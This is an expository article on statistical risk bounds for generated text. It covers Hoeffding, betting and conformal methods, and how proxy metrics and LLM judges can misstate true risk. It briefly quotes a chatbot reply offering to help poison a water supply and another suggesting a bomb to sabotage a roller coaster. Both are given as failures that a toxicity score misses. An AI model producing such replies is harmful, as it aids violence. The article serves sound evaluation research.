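# How certified risk bounds for generated text depend on the metric behind them

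## What a certified risk bound for generated text says

A certified risk bound is an upper limit on how badly a machine-learning system performs across all the inputs it will meet. Statisticians compute it from a sample of those inputs, and it holds with a stated confidence. Much of the early work concerned systems that sort inputs into classes. In recent years researchers have applied the same methods to language models that write free text, such as summaries, chat replies or code. The statistics carry over fairly well, but researchers must first turn each piece of text into a number, which is harder. The bound then applies to that number.

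### A hospital chooses a prompt

A hospital might want a language model to shorten patients' long, muddled questions for doctors. The staff have written several candidate prompts. A prompt is the instruction sent to the model with each patient's message, perhaps along with a few worked examples. One candidate describes the model as a medical expert, and another describes it as never missing crucial details. Choosing between them is model selection, because the same model behaves as two different systems under two prompts.

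Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Prompt Risk Control*. They used different prompts to have Falcon Instruct, a 40-billion-parameter model, summarise patients' questions from MeQSum, a public dataset. Each question comes with a reference summary written by a medical expert. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how far an output repeats the reference's words in the same order. The *loss* for each output is one minus its score, so lower is better. The *risk* summarises the loss over the whole population of inputs. It is often the mean, but it can also be the value at risk (VaR), which is the loss at a chosen quantile, or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss beyond that quantile.

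Nobody can observe the risk directly, since the population includes messages that patients have not yet written. So the hospital draws a validation sample, say 500 past messages with reference summaries, and runs every candidate prompt on all of them. A statistical procedure turns the 500 losses for each prompt into an upper limit on that prompt's risk. The hospital keeps the prompts whose limit is at most α, the highest risk it will tolerate. It can then state:

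P(risk ≤ α for every prompt it kept) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05 this is a 95% guarantee, where the probability refers to the draw of the 500 messages. If many hospitals each drew their own sample and followed the same procedure, at least 95% of them would end up with a set of prompts that all respect the limit. As Zollo and colleagues point out, the guarantee does not apply to any individual patient. It also requires that the sample come from the same distribution as the messages the system will receive in use.

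In the experiment, Zollo and colleagues bounded the Gini coefficient of the loss, rather than its mean or a tail average, at α = 0.33. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the loss falls across patients, so it can be low even when the summaries are bad, provided they are about equally bad for everyone. Among the prompts that passed, they chose the one with the best average ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L was therefore used both to certify prompts and to select among them, and these uses place different demands on the metric.

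### Many good answers and no label to match

The loss for a classifier is easy to define. If an expert has recorded whether an X-ray shows a fracture, the loss is 1 when the prediction differs from the record and 0 otherwise. Some generated text can be scored almost as simply. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies structured outputs: names picked out of a passage, fields in a data record, and short factual answers. A program can compare these with a ground truth item by item. Kotte reports an average loss of 0.033 on record extraction and 0.80 on one set of open factual questions, from which a reader can tell roughly what went wrong and how often.

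A summary has no such label. One patient in MeQSum asks whether moderate drinking is all right while taking Ampicillin. The reference summary reads "Can I drink alcohol while taking Amoxicillin?", which names a different drug. Now score three possible outputs against it, counting exact words:

| Output | ROUGE-L loss | Faithful to the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Can I drink alcohol while taking Amoxicillin? | 0 | No, wrong drug |
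| Can I drink alcohol while taking Ampicillin? | 0.14 | Yes |
| Is moderate drinking safe with ampicillin? | 1 | Yes |

The only wrong summary gets a perfect score, and the one that best preserves the patient's question gets the worst score possible. The error in the reference is bad luck, not carelessness. According to *Clinical Text Summarization*, which used the same data, three medical experts wrote the condensed questions, and two physicians validated them with high agreement. But even with the drug's name corrected in the reference, the output in the third row would still have a loss of about 0.85, only because it uses different words.

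*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* scored handoff notes for 1,600 patients against references prepared by the study's annotators. Notes written by a model reached a ROUGE-L of 0.391, while the physicians' own notes reached 0.154. If loss is one minus ROUGE-L, those scores give losses of about 0.61 and 0.85, so under a limit of 0.7 the model's notes would pass and the physicians' would fail. Perhaps the model's notes were closer to what a handoff note should contain, since a second automatic score, which compared the notes with the source records, also favoured them. But a naive reader would take a loss of 0.85 to mean that the physicians' notes were 85% bad, which is hard to believe of working physicians.

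Zollo and colleagues found losses of the same size. On two sets of news articles, summaries from a small Llama 2 model scored between 0.15 and 0.20, so the losses were between 0.8 and 0.85 and the bounds were too close to the maximum to be informative. They concluded that a model may need to be accurate enough before anyone can certify it at a useful level. They may well be right, but the physicians' score suggests another possibility, though the tasks differ. Some of those summaries may have been fine, and the metric may have been unable to measure their quality.

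In their survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), who include Zollo, say that applying these bounds to classification is straightforward, but that applying them to summarisation, chat and code is still an open problem. They add that most experiments on the uncertainty of language models use tasks such as trivia questions, which often have one right answer, whereas much real use consists of open-ended requests with several reasonable answers. They consider it unclear how far results from such experiments apply to open-ended requests.

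### The loss one cares about and the loss one computes

The hospital cares about the *target loss*, which might be 1 if a qualified doctor would call the summary wrong or harmful and 0 otherwise. A program computes the *proxy loss* in its place. Each loss has its own risk, and the *metric gap* is the target risk minus the proxy risk for the same system and the same inputs.

A certified bound limits the risk only for the loss used to compute it. If that loss was based on ROUGE-L, the hospital has a limit on average disagreement in wording. To get a limit on harmful summaries, it would have to add the metric gap, and ROUGE-L scores contain no information about the size of that gap, whether there are 500 of them or 50,000. A larger sample only reduces the allowance for an unlucky sample.

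In the limitations of *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen prompts will produce the desired outcomes only if the loss function accurately evaluates the quality of the output. They call the evaluation of generated text an open challenge and name ROUGE among the prominent metrics that fall short. They expect the problem to shrink because better metrics "will directly improve the strength of the guarantees". That is plausible, but a stronger guarantee may not have a lower limit. A metric that catches errors ROUGE-L misses may well raise the limit, making the guarantee look worse even though it is more useful.

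In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) assume the same condition. Their method samples answers from a model until the set contains, with high probability, at least one acceptable answer. An answer is acceptable if an "admission function" returns 1 for it rather than 0. Assumption 3 is that this function "is a good proxy for assessing generation quality". For news summaries, they accepted any output with a ROUGE-L of at least 0.35 against the human references, a threshold they picked by manual checking. For trivia questions, they required an exact match. For chest X-ray reports, they ran an automatic labeller over the generated report and the radiologist's, and required all 14 labels to agree.

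Quach and colleagues say that real users would be the most reliable admission function but are often too expensive. As a partial solution, they suggest a proxy that never admits an output a competent person would reject. The guarantee then holds for true acceptability as well, because the proxy's only errors are rejections of acceptable outputs. In the terms used here, the proxy loss is at least as large as the target loss on every output, so the metric gap cannot be positive.

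The condition is demanding. A ROUGE-L threshold of 0.35 does not meet it, since a summary can repeat most of a reference and reverse its meaning with a "not". The 14 labels do not meet it either, because they do not distinguish left from right. In one of the paper's own examples, a report that places scarring in the wrong lung passes. Word-for-word matching is much safer, although it still accepts a wrong answer when the reference is wrong, as with the Amoxicillin reference. But it is useless for summaries of any real length, because hardly any good summary would pass. For free text, then, the proxies strict enough to be safe tend to reject nearly everything, and the ones people use in practice do not meet the condition.

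Newer methods have kept this structure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) bounds the error rate of a *judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers, over the cases where the judge does not abstain. An error is a verdict that differs from the true label, which comes either from human annotation or from applying a cut-off to a similarity score against a reference. The guarantee therefore limits how often the judge disagrees with people or with another proxy, depending on which labels are used.

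### Order and level

How good a proxy has to be depends on what the hospital uses it for. To select a prompt, the hospital needs a proxy that ranks the candidates correctly. A proxy can do that perfectly and still give the wrong level of risk, which makes it unsuitable for certifying a prompt, because certification compares the proxy risk with a fixed limit α.

Suppose the hospital replaces ROUGE-L with an automatic checker that flags bad summaries, and sets α at 10%. To exclude sampling error, suppose also that all the risks below are known exactly. The numbers are invented.

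| Prompt | Doctors would reject (target risk) | Checker flags (proxy risk) | Metric gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 2% | 6 points |
| B | 14% | 5% | 9 points |
| C | 21% | 9% | 12 points |

The checker ranks the prompts exactly as doctors would, so if the hospital deploys the prompt with the fewest flags, it gets A, the right choice. But the checker doesn't work for certification, because all three prompts pass at 10% and only A should. This can do harm if the hospital follows the two-step procedure that Zollo and colleagues suggest, certifying a set of prompts first and then choosing within the set by some other measure. If C writes the shortest summaries and the hospital likes them short, it will deploy a system that fails 20% of patients even though it was certified at 10%.

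Rank statistics don't detect this. Halving every figure in the checker's column would leave the order the same but lower every certified limit by about half. The opposite error also occurs. If ROUGE-L gave the three prompts mean losses of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.66, the order would again be right, but none of them would pass at 0.10. The hospital could raise α, but it can't tell which ROUGE-L loss corresponds to one rejected summary in ten unless doctors read some of the summaries.

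*Judging the Judges* (2024) compared automatic graders with human ones and found that a simple lexical match ranked models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 did, although its scores were much further from the human scores. Even judges that agreed closely with people gave scores that were up to 5 points off in some cases. An error of that size would rarely change the ranking of models that differ widely, but it is half of a 10% risk limit.

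Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, found something similar for judges that grade answers about images on a scale from 1 to 5. Of three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest correlation with human ratings (0.46) but also the largest average error (1.12 points). Phi-4 had the lowest correlation (0.30) and the smallest error (1.01). All three pushed scores towards the middle, often giving about 3 to answers that people had rated 1. This is especially harmful for a risk bound, because the answers that should make up the bad tail no longer get low scores. However, even a correlation of 0.46 is modest, and each answer had only one human rating, so part of the scatter may come from the raters. On a captioning dataset with several raters per item, the same method gave uncertainty intervals 4.5 times narrower.

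Asking judges to compare outputs in pairs often works better than asking for scores, but it does not help with certification. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) examined why pairwise comparison works better when language models review papers. Measured against human scores, its ordering was no better. Its advantage came from where the absolute ratings fell on the scale, and disappeared after recalibration to each method's own base rate. Pairwise comparison avoids this weakness because it does not report a level, which is fine for selecting an output, but certification needs a level. As *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, a comparison can show that A beats B but not that both are bad. A hospital comparing three poor prompts would learn which was the least poor, but would have no reason to suspect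 that it should deploy none of them.

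## From scored outputs to a risk bound

Before looking at any scores, the hospital fixes the candidate prompts, the loss, the limit α and the error probability δ. It then samples messages, generates and scores the summaries, bounds each prompt's risk and keeps the prompts whose bound is at most α. If no prompt qualifies, it certifies nothing.

The model has to run the same way during the test as it will in use. Zollo and colleagues assume that the randomness setting stays the same and that a company offering the model online does not change the model without notice. Most of the statistical work is in computing the bound.

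### The allowance for an unlucky sample

Suppose the 500 summaries written under one prompt have a mean loss of 0.20. The true mean could be higher, because the sample may happen to contain easy messages. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely a large shortfall is. For n independent losses between 0 and 1,

P(true mean − sample mean ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives an upper limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

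sample mean + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With n = 500 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.00/1000), or about 0.055, so the hospital can certify a mean loss of at most 0.255. It would need 2,000 messages to halve the margin.

Hoeffding's margin depends only on n and δ, so it is the same for every set of losses. Other bounds make more use of the data. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which combines a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality with a comparison to the binomial distribution. It helps most when failures are rare. If every loss is 0 or 1, the paper recommends the exact binomial bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound. With 10 failures in 500 outputs, Hoeffding's limit is 0.075 and the exact limit is about 0.034.

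The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the standard deviation of the losses, σ. Its margin is σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)), which is small when most outputs score about the same. This table gives the upper limits for 500 outputs with a mean loss of 0.20 and δ = 0.05:

| Bound | Every loss is 0 or 1 | Graded losses, σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.240 | 0.240 |
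| Exact binomial | 0.232 | does not apply |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.266 | 0.229 |

Empirical Bernstein is the best of these for the graded losses and the worst for pass-or-fail losses. Kotte found a similar reversal in a study of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. At strict targets, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 combinations, empirical Bernstein 72, and a bound based on betting 80. At looser targets, Hoeffding's bound sometimes beat empirical Bernstein. Most combinations failed under every bound, largely because the model's mean loss was already above α, a problem that a tighter bound can't fix.

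The betting bound is based on a hypothetical gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, output by output, that the losses will average less than some value R. If the true risk is R or more, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. So if the money reaches 1/δ, the hospital can rule out a risk of R or more. The smallest R it can rule out is the upper limit. Bates and colleagues compared the bounds on simulated losses and recommend this one for any bounded loss that can take values other than 0 and 1. By their rule of thumb, a sample is large enough when the limit is within 10% of the true risk, which took about 1,000 points for risks near 0.1, a few thousand near 0.01, and about 10,000 near 0.001.

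### Testing twenty prompts at once

If the hospital tests 20 prompts and allows each a 5% chance of a limit that is too low, the chance of at least one such error can be much higher than 5%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which splits δ equally among the prompts. Each prompt gets δ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the Hoeffding margin grows from 0.055 to about 0.077. A prompt with a mean loss of 0.20 then has a limit of 0.277. The margin grows slowly with the number of prompts and would be about 0.10 for 1,000 prompts.

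In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general method. For each candidate, they test the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α, and certify the candidate if they can reject that hypothesis. The p-value is an upper bound on the probability of such a low sample mean if the hypothesis were true. With Hoeffding's inequality, it is exp(−2n(α − sample mean)²) when the sample mean is below α. For α = 0.26 and a sample mean of 0.20, the p-value is 0.027. This is low enough to certify a prompt at δ = 0.05 if it is the only one tested, but not if it is one of 20 tested with the Bonferroni correction.

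Any testing procedure works if it keeps the probability of making one or more false rejections at or below δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the candidates that pass have a risk of at most α. The user can choose any of them, even by looking at the same data again, so the hospital can certify first and pick its favourite afterwards.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids splitting δ. The hospital ranks its prompts in advance, using other data, and tests them in that order at the full δ until one fails. An error can occur only if the first truly unacceptable prompt in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ. In the example above, the prompt with a mean loss of 0.20 would pass at α = 0.26 if every prompt ahead of it had passed. One weak prompt near the front would end the procedure, so the method suits candidates that the hospital can rank well beforehand.

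Both procedures need a list of candidates that does not depend on the certification data. This requirement is awkward now that people often use language models to write and revise prompts. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) deal with it in two ways in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*. Their system is a guardrail, a language model prompted to block or allow incoming requests, and the risk is the share of malicious requests it lets through. In their simpler method, a program writes a pool of prompts from separate training data. They then compute exact binomial bounds with the Bonferroni correction and choose the certified prompt that lets through the most harmless requests.

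Their other method writes new prompts based on earlier certification results, while restricting the information the search program receives. For each new prompt, the program first computes a limit from the training data, and it uses the certification data only if that limit is at most α. If the training limit is more cautious than the certification limit, the program receives only confirmation that the check succeeded. Otherwise it receives a rounded figure and uses up part of a fixed budget, and the search stops when the budget runs out. Jawad and colleagues report that the selected prompts consistently met the target on held-out tests across four datasets, and that the adaptive method was most useful when the fixed pool contained no good prompt that could pass.

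### Conformal risk control

Some systems have a dial that makes them more cautious. Suppose the hospital shows the doctor several candidate summaries of each message, and counts a loss of 1 when none of them is acceptable. Showing more summaries can only lower the loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for setting such a dial. Let λ be the setting, with higher values more cautious, and let B be the largest possible loss. The rule chooses the smallest λ for which

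(n/(n + 1)) × (mean loss on the sample at λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 500 messages, B = 1 and α = 0.20, the mean loss on the sample can be as high as 0.198. Under Hoeffding's bound, it could be no higher than 0.145.

The rule is more lenient because its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee has no δ and only bounds the expected loss on the next message by α, averaged over the draw of both the sample and the message. If many hospitals used the rule, their average risk would be at most α, but some of them, perhaps nearly half, could exceed it. A regulator looking at one hospital would probably want the high-probability version.

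The proof starts with a hypothetical λ chosen using all n + 1 losses, including the next message's, so that their average is at most α. If the messages are exchangeable, meaning that any order is equally likely, the next message's expected loss is also at most α. The hospital doesn't know that loss, so it uses the worst possible value, B, in its place. The resulting setting is at least as cautious as the hypothetical one. A more cautious setting never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

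The last step requires a *monotone* loss, meaning that for every message the loss never rises as λ rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α is. The rule doesn't suit prompts, because they have no natural order from less to more cautious. *Learn then Test* doesn't require such an order. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) uses it because the risk was not monotone for many of the models and datasets in its experiments.

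*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyzes the rule when losses are not monotone and the list of m settings is finite. If the losses are independent and the last setting has a true risk of at most α, the expected loss exceeds α by at most an amount of order √(log m / n). For 100 settings, this amount is 0.056 with 1,000 points and 0.018 with 10,000. For 20 settings and 500 points it is 0.069, nearly as large as the 0.077 that Hoeffding's bound requires for 20 prompts. Without monotonicity, the rule therefore loses most of its advantage, and its guarantee still holds only on average.

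### Bounding the tail and the spread

A low mean can hide a group that the system serves badly. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives an example from tool calls, the structured commands a language model uses to operate other software. A 1% limit on violations applies to a pool of several kinds of high-risk field, including credentials. If credentials made up 5% of the pool, the limit would allow violations in up to 20% of credential fields.

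When the hospital doesn't know the groups in advance, it can bound the distribution of losses instead. The blog post *Three versions of risk-controlling prediction sets* (2023) argues for guarantees of the form "at least this share of new cases will have a loss below this level", rather than limits on the mean. A bound on value at risk (VaR) has this form. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) derives such bounds, and many others, from a confidence band.

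For each value x, let F(x) be the share of the population whose loss is at most x. The sample's estimate of this curve may be too favourable, but lowering it by a suitable margin produces a curve that lies on or below F everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the simplest version, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the margin is again √(ln(1/δ)/2n), or 0.055 for 500 outputs. To bound VaR at the 90% quantile, the hospital sorts its losses and takes the one at 95.5%, the 478th smallest. For the 95% quantile it would need the loss at 100.5%, which does not exist, so the limit is the maximum possible loss, 1.

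The limit on CVaR is even looser, because the method counts the worst 5.5% of outputs as having a loss of 1, which the sample can't rule out. That is more than half of the worst tenth, so the limit on CVaR at 90% is at least 0.55 however good the summaries are. Snell and colleagues use a band based on the Berk–Jones statistic, which is tighter in the tails, and a truncated version that concentrates on the part of the distribution that matters for the chosen risk. One band gives valid limits on the mean, VaR and CVaR together. For m prompts, they compute each band with δ/m.

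These bounds are still conservative. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, tested several methods on classification and image tasks with 200 calibration points and 1,000 repetitions. When they used CVaR to limit missed labels in photographs, the Berk–Jones method never exceeded the target, but its risk averaged 0.325 below it. Their own method reduced the average gap to 0.082 and stayed within the target in 95.9% of repetitions. Another recent method, whose guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit, stayed within the target in 84.1%, which they count as a failure. Tail bounds on generated text could probably improve in a similar way, though these experiments did not include generated text.

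The Gini coefficient needs a band on both sides. If X and X′ are the losses of two randomly chosen patients, it equals the mean of |X − X′| divided by twice the mean of X. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, bound it from upper and lower limits, U(p) and L(p), on the loss at each quantile p:

Gini ≤ ∫ 2p U(p) dp / ∫ L(p) dp − 1

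The lower limit matters because the Gini coefficient divides by the mean loss, so the same total difference between patients gives a higher coefficient when losses are small.

### The three Prompt Risk Control experiments

Zollo and colleagues tested three of these bounds. The models they used date from 2023 or earlier, so the experiments are now interesting mainly for their design and choice of losses.

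**Code.** They had the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model try to solve short Python exercises from the MBPP dataset. The loss, based on pass@10, was 0 if at least one of ten attempts passed all the unit tests and 1 if none did. In each of 100 trials, they drew 500 exercises, computed a bound on the mean loss with δ = 0.05, and compared it with the mean loss on the remaining exercises. The prompt was fixed, so the bound needed no correction for multiple candidates. They ran the experiment once without worked examples and once with three. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound was tighter than Hoeffding's and stayed close to the observed mean.

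The loss depends only on the unit tests, which the model could read in its prompt. It does not count errors on other inputs, security flaws or unreadable code. Because pass@10 takes the best of ten attempts, a bound on it does not show how often a single attempt fails. If each attempt at an exercise had an independent 20% chance of passing, all ten would fail only 11% of the time, but a user who received a single program would face an 80% failure rate.

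In the chat experiment, Zollo and colleagues wanted a helpful chatbot that seldom produced toxic text. Flan-T5-XXL, with 11.3 billion parameters, answered questions from Anthropic's dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. Detoxify, a classifier, scored each reply on six kinds of toxicity, and the loss was the highest of the six scores. Using 20 prompts, 3,500 questions and a Berk–Jones band, the team required VaR at the 92.5% quantile to be at most 0.05, with 95% confidence. Among the prompts that passed, they chose the one with the best average score from a separate helpfulness model. On held-out questions, this prompt stayed under the limit, but the prompt with the best helpfulness score overall did not.

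The large sample was useful because with 500 questions and δ split over 20 prompts, the simplest band would have a margin of 0.077. Since 0.925 + 0.077 is more than 1, that band could not have given an informative limit. Even a valid limit at this quantile does not restrict the worst 7.5% of replies, which would be 75,000 in a million.

Detoxify scored the wording of the reply without seeing the question. It did catch some dangerous content. Under the most helpful prompt, the reply at the 92.5% quantile suggested sabotaging a roller coaster with a bomb. But in another example from the paper, a user asks about the best way to poison a large water supply, and the chatbot replies, "I can help with that. What kind of poisoning are you interested in?" This reply is alarming because it offers to help with a poisoning, but it contains no insult, obscenity or threat, so a toxicity score computed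 from the reply alone may well miss the danger.

In the MeQSum experiment on medical summaries, Zollo and colleagues found a trade-off between the average ROUGE-L score and the bound on the Gini coefficient, which they computed from 500 questions. Losses were less evenly distributed for the prompt with the best average score than for the prompt they chose under a constraint on that bound.

A patient may seem badly served only because the single reference summary uses unusual words. The Gini coefficient can also make uniformly poor results look fair. Suppose one prompt gives half the patients a loss of 0.1 and the other half 0.3, for a Gini coefficient of 0.25. Another prompt gives half of them 0.80 and the rest 0.85, and looks far fairer because its coefficient is about 0.015. A metric that gives nearly all summaries poor scores, whether they are good or bad, lowers the coefficient in the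 same way. A low limit on the Gini coefficient is therefore weak evidence of fair treatment unless the metric can distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

More recent applications often certify narrower losses. Kotte compares outputs with known answers, Jawad and colleagues use labels to count missed attacks, and *Beyond Aggregate Risk* counts fields that break a rule. Such pass-or-fail losses allow exact binomial bounds, and it is fairly clear what a failure means. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) considers how separate checks at each stage could limit the overall risk of a system that passes questions from one model to another. But none of this work makes it easier to define a loss for a free-text summary.

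### What the proofs use

Yang and colleagues say that Prompt Risk Control works with any bounded loss, such as accuracy, ROUGE or toxicity. This makes it widely applicable, but it also means that the mathematics places no demands on what the loss measures. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality shows why. Write R for the true mean and Lᵢ for the individual losses. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

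P(R − sample mean ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−snε) × E[exp(s Σ(R − Lᵢ))]

The losses are independent, so the expectation on the right is a product of n expectations. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, so each expectation is at most exp(s²/8). Setting s = 4ε gives the bound exp(−2nε²). The proof uses no other fact about the losses.

The other methods need few additional assumptions. The confidence bands assume independent draws and, for the part of the tail beyond the sample, a known maximum loss. Conformal risk control assumes exchangeability instead of independence, and also assumes monotonicity. The Bonferroni correction only adds up error probabilities.

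Each of these conditions can fail. If the hospital's 500 messages came from only 50 patients, they would not be independent, and the margin would be too small. The messages must also come from the population the system will serve. When Kotte set thresholds for withholding outputs on one dataset and applied them to another, the risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Zollo and colleagues offer a correction for some changes in the mix of inputs and tested it on deliberately harmful questions.

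Boundedness is easier to arrange. Any loss with a known range can be rescaled, although the margin grows with that range. The margin is 0.22 points for a grade from 1 to 5, compared with 0.055 for a loss between 0 and 1. For a loss with no upper limit, Bates and colleagues show that no useful finite-sample bound on the mean exists without further assumptions, because the sample could miss a very rare and enormous loss.

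A meaningless loss can satisfy all these conditions. Suppose the hospital counted a summary as a failure only if it contained the word "giraffe". None of the 500 summaries does, so the sample mean is 0, and the exact binomial bound puts the failure rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence. This bound would be valid even if half the summaries named the wrong drug.

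## How errors in the score change what the bound means

For any output, the target loss equals the proxy loss plus the difference between the two, so averaging over the whole population gives

target risk = proxy risk + metric gap

where the metric gap is the average of (target loss − proxy loss). Suppose U is an upper limit on the proxy risk with error probability δ₁, and G is an upper limit on the gap with error probability δ₂. Then the target risk is at most U + G with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂.

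To determine G, the hospital needs target losses for at least some outputs, or a good argument that the metric never understates the target loss. If it knows only that losses lie between 0 and 1, the gap could be as large as 1 minus the proxy risk, so the limit on the target risk is 1.

### Pass-or-fail scores

When a judge passes or fails each output, two rates describe its errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true failures that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. If a system truly fails at rate π, the flags consist of TPR × π caught failures and FPR × (1 − π) false alarms. Adding these gives

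observed failure rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × π

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to translate a limit on true failures into a limit on flags. The slope, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to failure.

Take a judge with a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.01, and a system that truly fails 15% of the time. Out of 10,000 outputs, the expected counts are:

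| | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 1,500 | 750 |
| Good outputs | 8,500 | 85 |
| Total | 10,000 | 835 |

The observed failure rate is 8.35%. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 1.2 points, so the limit is about 9.6% and the hospital certifies the system at α = 10%. About 94 samples in 100 would lead to the same decision. The statistics are correct, because the judge would flag fewer than 10% of the system's outputs. But the metric gap is 6.65 points, which comes from 750 missed failures minus 85 false alarms.

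With a million outputs, the limit falls to about 8.5%, even further below 15%. More data can also make the test more lenient. A system that fails 17% of the time has an expected observed rate of 9.3%. With 10,000 outputs, its limit would usually be above 10% and the hospital would reject it, but with a million the limit would be about 9.5% and the hospital would certify it. As the sample grows, the hospital eventually accepts every system with a true failure rate below 18.4%. To enforce a true limit of 10%, it would need to require an observed rate below 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.10, or 5.9%.

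The judge in this example is not unusually bad. Its J is 0.49, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports values from 0.09 to 0.67 for two judges grading exam answers. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which judges that tended to accept answers recognised fewer than a quarter of the bad ones. If the judge in the example had a TPR of 0.25 and the same FPR, the hospital could certify, at α = 6%, the system that fails 15% of the time.

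The formula is exact for any one system, but the two rates can change from one system to the next. On Fiedler's biology questions, the same judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. These differences can reverse a ranking. On the maths questions, the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but one judge's raw scores ranked them in the wrong order, 4.6 points apart. So a hospital that measures the rates for one prompt can't safely assume they hold for others. If it picks the prompt with the fewest flags, it will tend to favour prompts whose failures the judge misses.

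### A valid bound that nothing can pass

False alarms have the opposite effect. Setting the observed rate equal to π in the formula shows where the two kinds of error cancel:

π = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR)

The judge overstates failure rates below this one and understates those above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same effect with a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. In the terms used here, its TPR is 0.7 and its FPR is 0.1, so the errors cancel at a failure rate of 25%. For the judge in the example above, they cancel at 2%, so it understates the failure rate of any system that fails more often than that.

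Suppose a stricter judge has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.12. Its errors cancel when the true failure rate is about 71%. Below that rate it overestimates failures, so its bound is valid for any system a hospital would consider. But a system that fails only 3% of the time would have an observed rate of 14.5%, and with 10,000 outputs the bound would be 15.7%. Even a system that never failed would have 12% of its outputs flagged, so no sample size would let it pass at α = 10%.

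If the hospital knew both rates exactly, it could still convert the 15.7% limit on flags into a 4.5% limit on true failures. In practice, it would have to estimate the rates from human labels, which adds uncertainty.

An overly strict judge is safer than a lenient one and easier to notice, because good systems keep failing and people investigate. When a lenient judge lets systems earn certificates, people have little reason to check it. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), real judges both reject good outputs and accept bad ones often enough to matter, so whether the score overstates or understates the risk depends on the system as well as the judge.

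### Random and one-sided errors

The direction of a judge's errors matters more than their frequency. Suppose 1,000 outputs include 100 true failures, and three judges each give 50 wrong verdicts, so each agrees with the doctors 95% of the time.

| The 50 wrong verdicts | Failures missed | False alarms | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 5% of each group | 5 | 45 | 14% |
| All missed failures | 50 | 0 | 5% |
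| All false alarms | 0 | 50 | 15% |

When fewer than half of the outputs are bad, random errors in pass-or-fail verdicts raise the observed rate of bad outputs, because they affect more good outputs than bad ones. If a share ε of all verdicts flips at random, the TPR is 1 − ε and the FPR is ε, so the observed rate is ε + (1 − 2ε)π, where π is the true rate. For any ε below one half, the flips push the observed rate towards 50%, which makes the bound more cautious for most systems.

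Three recent experiments found this pattern. In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) filter the claims a vision-language model makes about an image, keeping only those that score above a threshold set with labelled examples. They randomly flipped 5%, 10% and 15% of those labels and recalculated the threshold. With 15% flipped, the true risk fell from 0.054 to below 0.001, but the share of responses that lost all their claims rose from 25% to 77%.

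In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 10% of the labels reduced the share of questions answered even more, from 85% to 8.5%, while violations of the risk limit fell from 0.11 to 0. *SCOPE* (2026) calibrates judges that compare pairs of answers. Their error rate stayed below the 10% target with up to 20% of the calibration preferences flipped, but they again abstained more often.

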